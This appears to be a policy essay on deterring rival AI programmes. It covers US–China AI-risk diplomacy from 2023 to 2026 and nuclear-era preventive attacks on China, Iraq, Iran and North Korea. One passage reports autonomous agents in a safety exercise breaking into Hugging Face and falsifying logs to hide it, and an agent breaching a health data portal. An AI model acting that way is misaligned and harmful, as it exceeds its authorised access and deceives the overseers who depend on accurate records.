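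Import AI observes that these findings put people who warn governments about AI in a difficult position. Persuading leaders that AI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, they have to hope that powerful machines will bring stability. Educating leaders about AI would make a cautious state's threats believable, but its rival would also learn how much it could gain by ignoring them.

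### Whether the harm would outweigh the prize

The bolder state may believe a threat and still continue its project if it expects to gain permanent dominance. Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a government that expected this, so the cautious state would probably have to rely on punishment. He considers punishment far more dangerous than denial because it could lead to a wider war.

He does see one reason for hope, which is that many governments, like individuals, dislike risk. A government might refuse a gamble with a high chance of wasting a vast investment or starting a war, even if the average result looked favourable. The bolder state in the illustration considers only the average result, so a more risk-averse state would stop at a lower chance of attack.

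However, Abecassis thinks leaders might accept risks they would normally avoid because of fear, ambition, pressure at home, or a belief that a crisis is coming anyway. A government may also let private companies keep racing for fear of spoiling its chance to win. A threat to Washington or Beijing would then work only if that government was prepared to restrain its own companies.

Leaders who do not understand how AI will develop could become more careful or assume the worst. Abecassis suspects that neither China nor the United States would be content with second place. China intends to equal or surpass the United States through science and technology, and the United States may want to use AI to defend its values against a rising China. He also asks why states have restricted exports but have not already threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects. Perhaps governments do not yet see the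 danger, or would be unwilling to act even if they did.

### Earlier lines based on chips

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, so they think critics exaggerate the problem of timing. Many leading AI companies openly plan for AI to speed up AI research, so other governments at least know what to look for. If a recursion proved too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the lines earlier, with wider safety margins, and use inspections to support them.

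Abecassis proposes starting with the earlier lines by deterring the development of advanced AI altogether, for example by limiting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. A chip factory or a huge data centre is far easier to find than a new algorithm, and an attack is more likely to succeed before a project has the equipment it needs. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

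A limit on chips would be much clearer and easier to monitor. Two governments could argue about whether AI was doing most of a laboratory's research, but they could agree on a maximum number of chips in one place and count them. The limit would be less certain to catch every dangerous project, because better algorithms might let a developer do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did. It would probably have to become stricter over time, and a bolder state that already suspected its rival of trying to contain it would notice each new demand.

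A visible line might also be harder to enforce, because chips in a new building have not yet done anything dangerous. The cautious state in the illustration might gain by attacking early only if it were more than 62.5 percent sure the chips were for a project that would reach 82 rather than for ordinary services. A government reluctant to attack a laboratory in the middle of a recursion would probably be even more reluctant to attack a building site.

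An agreement could make such a threat easier to believe. If both states had accepted the limit and opened their data centres to inspectors, a state that broke it would reveal something about its intentions, and the other could respond with smaller measures before it considered force. Without an agreement, the bolder state would have to give up far more than the use of AI to build better AI. A strict limit on chips could deprive it of new medicines, economic growth and military uses that its rival did not fear. It might then value exceeding the limit so much that even the certainty of an attack would not make it comply.

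## Whether Washington and Beijing take each other's AI fears as sincere

A bolder state that doubts its rival's fear is harder to stop with threats, because it expects to lose ground by halting. American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, and the record of their talks gives some evidence of how much each side believes the other.

### Geneva and the nuclear agreement

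The two governments held their first high-level talks on AI risk in 2023 in Woodside, California. Xi Jinping appeared serious about creating an emergency channel, and a large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese delegates quickly turned the conversation to American export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back.

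Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". He also thinks they were less convinced than the Americans that AGI was the right goal, so loss of control seemed abstract to them and had little to do with how they saw AI spreading through China.

It matters which explanation counted for more. An accident or an alarming test might change the minds of officials who merely doubted the danger, but those who doubted American motives might come to accept that AI was dangerous and still reject every limit Washington proposed.

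Some Americans question Chinese sincerity too. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, suspects that the Chinese side understood more than it admitted. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he does not believe that China fell behind by choice. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says Americans in the field find it hard to believe that China isn't pursuing AGI. Some wonder whether China, despite its stated focus on practical applications, has a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders, however, take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value, according to the Los Angeles Times.

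The named witnesses to the Geneva meeting are American, and they spoke about it two years later. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the meeting more favourably, as a cautious but meaningful step towards managing the risks of new technology through direct communication.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that people must always control nuclear weapons. CISS describes this as a clear red line on the military use of AI. The agreement restricts how the two countries use AI, but neither has to stop building more capable systems. China was evidently willing to accept some limits despite its suspicion. This one was much easier to accept than a ceiling on development would have been, because it applied equally to both sides and slowed neither side's progress in AI.

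Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks with China, but found its attitude "far more laissez-faire". The US and Chinese governments held no further official AI dialogue in 2024 or 2025.

### Alarm over Mythos

Official interest in AI safety revived in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times reported alarm in both capitals and quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* calls this the first clear return of AI safety to the two countries' public agenda since the Geneva talks.

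After the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). But neither side's official summary explicitly mentioned technological competition, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Mythos posed a much more concrete danger than the one the Americans had raised in Geneva. A government did not have to believe in superintelligence to worry about a model that could break into its banks and databases. Its main worry might also have been that a foreign company had built the model. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some Chinese lab leaders have said they may never catch up. Chinese alarm over Mythos may therefore have reflected fear of American superiority as well as fear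 of AI.

Some Americans also had motives for talking that went beyond safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing. She said in July that dialogue let the United States see where China was going with AI, what had failed, and where its vulnerabilities lay, "much less how to exploit it". Chu was no longer in government, but a Chinese official who read her remarks would have had good reason to question the purpose of the talks.

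Meanwhile, Chinese experts were becoming more willing to discuss loss of control. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes one expert who wanted the new dialogue to cover loss of control in autonomous systems, along with cyberattacks, nuclear command and early warning. She also cautioned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

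In June the United States briefly suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. A government worried about cyberattacks had an obvious reason to do this while it worked out who could safely use them. But a government that wanted to keep the best AI for its own citizens might have done the same, and that motive was easy to believe because the suspension applied only to foreigners. Beijing could therefore learn little from the suspension about whether Washington's fears were sincere.

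### The incidents of the summer

During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

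These agents were far from the superintelligence that the Americans had worried about in Geneva, but they had done things to outsiders that their developers did not intend. That made runaway AI harder to dismiss as academic. Both incidents also involved an American company's systems, which supported the argument that American companies were taking the world towards the danger. The Los Angeles Times had expected China to make that argument in any negotiations.

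Xi emphasized AI safety in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists the speech with other Chinese statements going back to 2017. MIRI chose the statements to show that China wants to coordinate, so they are not a balanced sample of official opinion. But they show that Chinese leaders had discussed AI risk long before the summer of 2026, so the incidents may have strengthened an existing concern more than they created a new one.

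The incidents had a clearer effect on what the two governments might tell each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for one government to alert the other would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Officials had been considering an emergency channel since Woodside, and the incidents gave them a recent example of when they might use it.

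### The September call to slow down

American officials were still more worried about losing the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He believed America's large defence budget would be no protection. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that he also ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Trump had warned in late August that public opposition to data centres could give China the advantage.

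Four days after Bessent spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He thought a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger", and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

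Beijing's reaction to the essay is the best-documented case of a warning about AI being taken for containment. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Asked about the essay by a reporter, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) gives the official English version of his reply.

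Amodei is a company executive and could not commit the United States to anything, but his essay combined a fear of losing control of AI with a fear of Chinese domination. He could sincerely hold both, but in combining them he asked China to slow down while it was behind and to stay behind. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

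Chinese officials also considered AI dangerous. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China's minister of state security described six principal risks from AI in an essay published that same weekend, including a threat to the country's political regime. The minister also wanted China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage these risks. That Beijing still rejected an American remedy fits Sullivan's account of a trap better than his suggestion that China found the danger too abstract.

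Washington's complaints about copying gave Americans their own reasons for mistrust. On the day Bessent ruled out a pause, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from leading American models. They said the Chinese government might have known. Developers can use such material to build a cheaper model with similar abilities, a practice called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. Americans who believed the agencies could expect Chinese companies to keep copying during any slowdown and so catch up with the United States.

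### The incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, and on the night of 25 September the White House published a summary of their agreement. They would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the talks were not necessarily limited to systems far more capable than people.

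The quoted wording sets no capability threshold and, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, does not specify how serious an incident must be before one government should contact the other. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

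A threshold of that kind would depend on the damage done, so it would cover a weak model that disabled a hospital but not a far more powerful one that had not yet caused any harm. The channel could still make each side's fears easier to believe if both governments used it to report their own failures, because a government that admits to an embarrassing accident is probably not doing so just to slow its rival down.

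Trump quickly made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and put the lead at between one and two years. He did not say who "they" were. If he meant the Chinese, he was dismissing their concern about AI much as Beijing had dismissed Amodei's. If he meant the Americans who wanted a slowdown, he was questioning their motives rather than China's.

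### Liu Chong's graded responses

A few days after the summit, the Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposed a way of managing AI risk without a fixed limit. Liu directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal, and the Korean journalist 최 summarises it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

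Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Instead of abstract red lines, he wants a system in which the response becomes stronger or weaker as the risk changes. The two countries would begin by developing a common vocabulary that officials, companies and researchers could all understand. They would need shared answers to three questions:

- how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous;
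- what behaviour by a model counts as a security incident;
- when growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training.

The last question is almost a request for a danger threshold. Liu objects to fixing the answer in advance, but he does not suggest that training should never stop. On the imaginary scale used earlier, a graded system might require extra tests at 55, notification of the other government at 60 and slower training at 65, and both countries could revise the figures as they learned more.

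If each stage brought some response, a state would find it harder to creep past a limit unnoticed. But a bolder state could not be sure which stage would provoke an attack, and if the limits kept changing, it would have less reason to trust any assurance that it was safe below them.

Liu wants to keep safety separate from the wider competition so that a minimum of cooperation would survive if the rivalry grew worse. Neither country would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy. But he also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. American officials worried about copying might see this as a request for help in catching up. Liu was not speaking for the Chinese government, but his institute is connected to the security ministry, so officials would probably at least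 hear his argument.

### Shenzhen

By November the American government was describing the dialogue in more practical terms. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences. Comparing tests could help the governments understand each other's fears, but it would not commit them to stop if a model did badly.

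A few days before the summit, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for a slowdown.

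That same week, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Xi's government was protesting this new limit on Chinese AI when he told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI must always remain under human control.

Trump gave differing impressions of his position. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but also said of the technology that "we have to be careful". In Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by NPR, calls the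 announcement a significant change but notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

He had domestic reasons to sound more careful. NPR reports that technology outages in the United States had recently led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters from both parties had opposed unlimited data centre construction in the midterm elections. In the same press conference, he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell it none. A Chinese official could therefore hear an offer of joint safety measures and a promise of continued restrictions within minutes of each other.

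Bessent told CNBC that day that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. He said people should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him alongside Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. Like the nuclear agreement in Peru, the understanding would restrict how the two countries use AI but leave them free to make it more capable.

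No published text or reported understanding from 2024 to November 2026 sets a capability level at which either country must stop. The agreements cover nuclear weapons, military decisions and communication about accidents. The joint guardrails might include a capability limit, but by then Trump had announced only an intention to create them.

### Which state is the more cautious

In 2024 the United States seemed fairly clearly the more cautious country. American officials went to Geneva to discuss runaway AI, and the Chinese delegation showed little interest. By the autumn of 2026 Chinese leaders and official publications were warning about loss of control in stronger terms than Trump, who was boasting that he would not slow down. His remarks of 20 November narrowed the difference again.

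The answer also depends on the danger:

| Danger | What American officials have expressed | What Chinese officials or official outlets have expressed | Who has sounded more worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Concern in Geneva, then reluctance to add guardrails, then a promise of joint ones | Little interest in Geneva, then repeated warnings in 2026 | Washington in 2024, Beijing for much of 2026 |
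| Domination by a rival | Fear that a Chinese lead would make the defence budget irrelevant | Complaints about containment and an American monopoly | Washington, in its public language |
| Threats to the political regime | Little in these exchanges | One of the security minister's six main risks | Beijing |
| Military decisions without people | Support for human involvement | Agreement on nuclear weapons, and support for human control generally | Neither, clearly |

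A state can sound worried about AI without having a low threshold for calling it dangerous. Beijing could insist on human control while believing that Chinese systems were far from escaping it. China is also behind the United States in AI, so strict rules on the most advanced systems would restrict American companies first, which gives Washington a reason to doubt Chinese warnings.

Chinese companies' work on AI makes the official warnings harder to interpret. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These companies are working towards the kind of process *Qiushi* warned about. Chinese companies, jacquesthibs thinks, are beginning to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, which might explain why they are not more frightened. Beijing could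 show that its fear was real by restraining its companies, just as Washington could by restraining OpenAI or Anthropic.

Opinion inside the United States is also divided. In November, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of superintelligence. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If politicians who agreed with her gained power, the United States could quickly become much more cautious than China.

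A rival would struggle to plan around a limit that changes with elections and accidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That may have been reassuring, but China would need any promise to hold under Trump's successor too.

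### Pressure without an explicit threat

Both sides have expressed suspicion of motives, most clearly in Beijing's response to Amodei. None of the official statements described above explicitly threatens sabotage or military action against the other country's AI, though a private warning might never have become public. The statements therefore don't show what either government would do if the other threatened to attack its AI projects, and the full argument about whose threshold governs remains untested.

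Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, came closest to making a threat. He said China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that its control of rare earths would deny the United States any chance of using AI for evil purposes, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao does not speak for the government, and he described withholding materials, not destroying data centres. He also objected to American dominance, and said this was why China was so committed to leading in AI.

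American chip controls put real pressure on Chinese AI, but they are not a test either, because they apply however careful Chinese developers are and Washington has not offered to lift them in return for a halt. China therefore has no terms to comply with and a strong reason to develop its own supply of chips. Trump acknowledged on 20 November that if the United States would not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves".

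## How states responded when threatened over nuclear programmes

There is no open threat against an AI project to study, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear weapons. China, Iraq, Iran and North Korea each alarmed a nuclear-armed state while they had no bomb of their own. Not all of them received a clear threat, and their responses ranged from bargaining to hiding their work and speeding it up.

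### China, 1963–64

President John F. Kennedy set his limit at China's first nuclear test. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that the president thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable", and that the United States should therefore be ready to act unless the Chinese agreed to stop. Bundy later dismissed White House discussions of an attack as mere talk. But in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified records to show that officials had planned air attacks and studied commando raids.

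In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban, from sabotage and blockades to a tactical nuclear strike. But their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic and thought Soviet approval would greatly improve the chances of success. That July, Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who played down the danger and predicted that a bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down.

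Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, did most to weaken the case for an attack. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because American forces could strike China but Chinese forces could not strike the United States. The following April he examined four kinds of attack:

- an American air raid;
- an air raid by Taiwan;
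- sabotage by agents already in China;
- sabotage by teams parachuted in from Taiwan.

A study of direct action against China's nuclear facilities estimated that even a successful attack would delay China's programme by only about four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Rostow (1964) sent the study to Bundy and, in *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, described it as the broad consensus of the officials who had discussed it.

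Johnson's first study lowered the estimate of how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, and his second drew attention to the drawbacks of an attack. Both therefore raised the level of threat at which the United States would act.

The United States decided whether to attack China's nuclear programme in September 1964, when satellite photographs suggested that the Chinese test site was nearly ready. McCone (1964) records in *Memorandum for the Record* that he had lunch on the 15th with Bundy and the secretaries of state and defence. According to Burr and Richelson, the four preferred to let the test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", though they were still willing to consider joint action with Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson, who was running for election as the candidate of peace, agreed the same day. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action,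 and the United States, though it feared a Chinese bomb, did not attack before China exploded its first one on 16 October.

An attack might well have hit the wrong target. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they mistook part of the Baotou plant for a plutonium reactor. In late August they predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. But a plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and China used uranium in its bomb. Robert Johnson thought a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but that would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

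The episode is weak evidence of how China would have answered an ultimatum, because China never received one. In early September 1964 an assistant secretary of state suggested hinting at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare for an attack and give it a justification for its bomb. Earlier American pressure had already had a similar effect. Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. When the Americans deployed nuclear weapons on Taiwan in 1958, he became more certain that his decision had been right.

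Kennedy's fears also proved exaggerated. Burr and Richelson judge that officials who expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious were far more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy. If the United States had treated the limit set by its most fearful president as binding, it would have risked a war over a danger it later lived with.

### Iraq after 1981

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor supplied by France, to make plutonium for a bomb, and chose to attack before the reactor started operating. It began with covert measures. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores in an explosion at a French plant in April 1979 and may have killed three engineers. Iraq continued the project, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16 aircraft destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes.

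Israel had complained publicly about the Iraqi programme for years, but it gave no ultimatum before the bombing. Iraq therefore had no terms to accept, and its behaviour afterwards is evidence of how states respond to attacks rather than threats.

Saddam Hussein responded by hiding Iraq's nuclear work and expanding it. He brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq would need something to deter Israel. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the new programme went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet security service, taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their facilities.

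Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, which would be more than 17 times as many people and 25 times as much money. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* puts both increases at tenfold. The programme clearly grew a great deal, but the exact figures are uncertain.

Historians also disagree about whether Iraq had a serious weapons programme when Israel attacked. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, citing a memoir by the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza. Others from the Iraqi programme dispute Hamza's honesty. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on several newer Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Her article, as quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability as "both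 directionless and disorganized".

The opposing view is that the bombing gained valuable time. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter considers the best defence of the raid, points out that Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Without Osirak, it had to enrich uranium, which was much harder. How much time this gained depends partly on how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium. Reiter collects several estimates, and a bomb needs at least 5 kilograms:

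| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | About 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest, though all are for one reactor of known design. The CIA thought Iraq could have raised output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the core with uranium, but it also thought inspectors or the French would probably have noticed.

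Reiter thinks Iraq could not have diverted the plutonium unnoticed at any of these rates. To make enough for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive fuel rods about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. The extra demand for fuel would also have alerted France, which could have cut off the supply. He adds that Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, so Iraq would probably have had no weapon by then even if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

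Braut-Hegghammer takes a view between these positions. She accepts that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but finds that a decade later the country was on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons. The raid seems to have delayed the plutonium route but made Saddam more determined to get a bomb by other means.

It also left Israel less able to see what Iraq was doing. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) cites the historian Avner Cohen, who says Israel remained unaware of Iraq's new efforts for most of the 1980s. In 1991, 43 days of bombing by an American-led coalition failed to destroy the programme. The programme ended only when United Nations teams dismantled the equipment on the ground, after Iraq had lost the war.

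### Iran and the line of 2012

Israel set a public red line for Iran, which it had never done for Iraq. At the United Nations on 27 September 2012, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu divided the making of a bomb into three stages of uranium enrichment. Iran was well into the second, enriching uranium to about 20 percent. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line' for action* reports that he demanded the world stop Iran before it completed this stage, which he expected it to do by the following summer at the latest.

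According to the Jerusalem Center, an Israeli think tank, he drew the line at enrichment rather than work on warheads because enrichment was fairly easy to check. A state can build a warhead in a small, hidden workshop, while international inspectors had access to Iran's large enrichment plants. BICOM, a British group that promotes understanding of Israel, reported that Iran had about 90 of the roughly 225 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent that it would need for one bomb, and was adding 15 kilograms a month. At that rate it would have reached the line in nine months.

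Netanyahu also left Iran a way to comply without closing its plants. BICOM notes that Iran could stop enriching uranium to 20 percent, ship that uranium abroad or turn it into reactor fuel. Naharnet reports that Netanyahu predicted Iran would back down when faced with a clear red line, and said that such lines prevent war. Iran's deputy ambassador replied that the allegations were baseless and the programme was exclusively peaceful.

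Iran stayed below the line. It converted part of its stock into oxide for reactor fuel, which would have taken time to turn back into a form suitable for further enrichment. By November 2013 it had slightly less than 200 kilograms left in gas form. If it had added 15 kilograms every month without converting any more, it would have had about 315.

Netanyahu's speech may not have been the reason for the conversion. Iran had begun it before he spoke, and said it needed the fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It was also under severe economic sanctions. Still, Israel had been hinting at an attack for some time, and if Iran wanted to avoid one, the conversion could have been a convenient way to concede without admitting it.

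The United States set a higher limit than Israel. President Barack Obama promised to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, but did not treat a stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent as a reason for war. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for 'Clear Red Line' on Iran* notes that the two allies disagreed about how urgent military action was. Israel would have found its limit harder to enforce, because Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow lay deep inside a mountain. The United States had bombs designed for such targets. Iran therefore had to consider both Israel's willingness to attack and America's ability to destroy Fordow.

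Over the next 12 years, Iran's behaviour changed with the terms it faced:

| Period | What Iran faced | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 to July 2015 | An interim deal with some relief from sanctions | Diluted or converted its 20 percent uranium gas |
| July 2015 to May 2018 | A full nuclear agreement with six powers | Limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stock to 300 kg |
| May 2018 to early 2021 | American withdrawal and renewed sanctions | Kept the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them |
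| April 2021 | An explosion at its Natanz plant, which it blamed on Israel | Began enriching to 60 percent within days |
| June 2025 | Israeli and American bombing | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Iran made its largest concessions when it received something in return. The 2015 agreement combined inspections and limits with a promise of sanctions relief, and it rolled Iran's programme back much further than Netanyahu's line required. The threat of attack may have helped bring Iran to the table, but the agreement broke down after President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. His withdrawal made any later American promise to leave a compliant Iran alone harder to believe.

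By 2022 Iran had more enriched uranium than the line Netanyahu announced in 2012 would have allowed, yet Israel did not openly attack the programme for another three years. When it did, on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Either Israel's threshold for attacking had always been far above the announced level, or it had changed since 2012. An Iranian official who had concluded from the three years without an open attack that Israel was bluffing would have been wrong.

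The attack also came two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow and two other nuclear sites. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned during the fighting that the operation might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. Eisenstadt, a military analyst at the Washington Institute, had forecast that after a strike Iran would probably try to rebuild in hidden or deeply buried sites, and that the attackers might need further covert action and strikes for months or years.

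Events since then have given some support to both. Inspectors could no longer account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent after Iran restricted their work, and by March 2026 Iran was again fighting the United States. But a country can hide a new programme for years, as Iraq did, so a lack of public evidence that Iran is building a bomb offers limited reassurance.

### North Korea, 1994 to 2006

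Even before it had tested a bomb, North Korea could have done severe damage in response to an attack on its nuclear programme. In spring 1994 it began removing about 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs, from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration sought United Nations sanctions, prepared to send more troops to South Korea and considered bombing Yongbyon. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

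American commanders had little doubt that North Korea would respond to an airstrike by invading the South. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who warned that if the United States attempted another Osirak, "they will be coming south". In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that in May 1994 military leaders told President Clinton they expected a war to kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military personnel in its first 90 days. The United States feared a North Korean bomb at least as much as it had feared a Chinese one, but the expected losses made its threshold for military action very high.

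The threat was still believable enough to worry both governments. In June the former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang and found North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, willing to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut down the reactor and let inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States and its partners promised two reactors less suited to making weapons, and fuel oil until the first was ready. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

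After being threatened over its plutonium work at Yongbyon, North Korea froze that work for eight years in return for compensation. During the freeze, according to American intelligence, it secretly pursued uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that inspectors at Yongbyon could not see.

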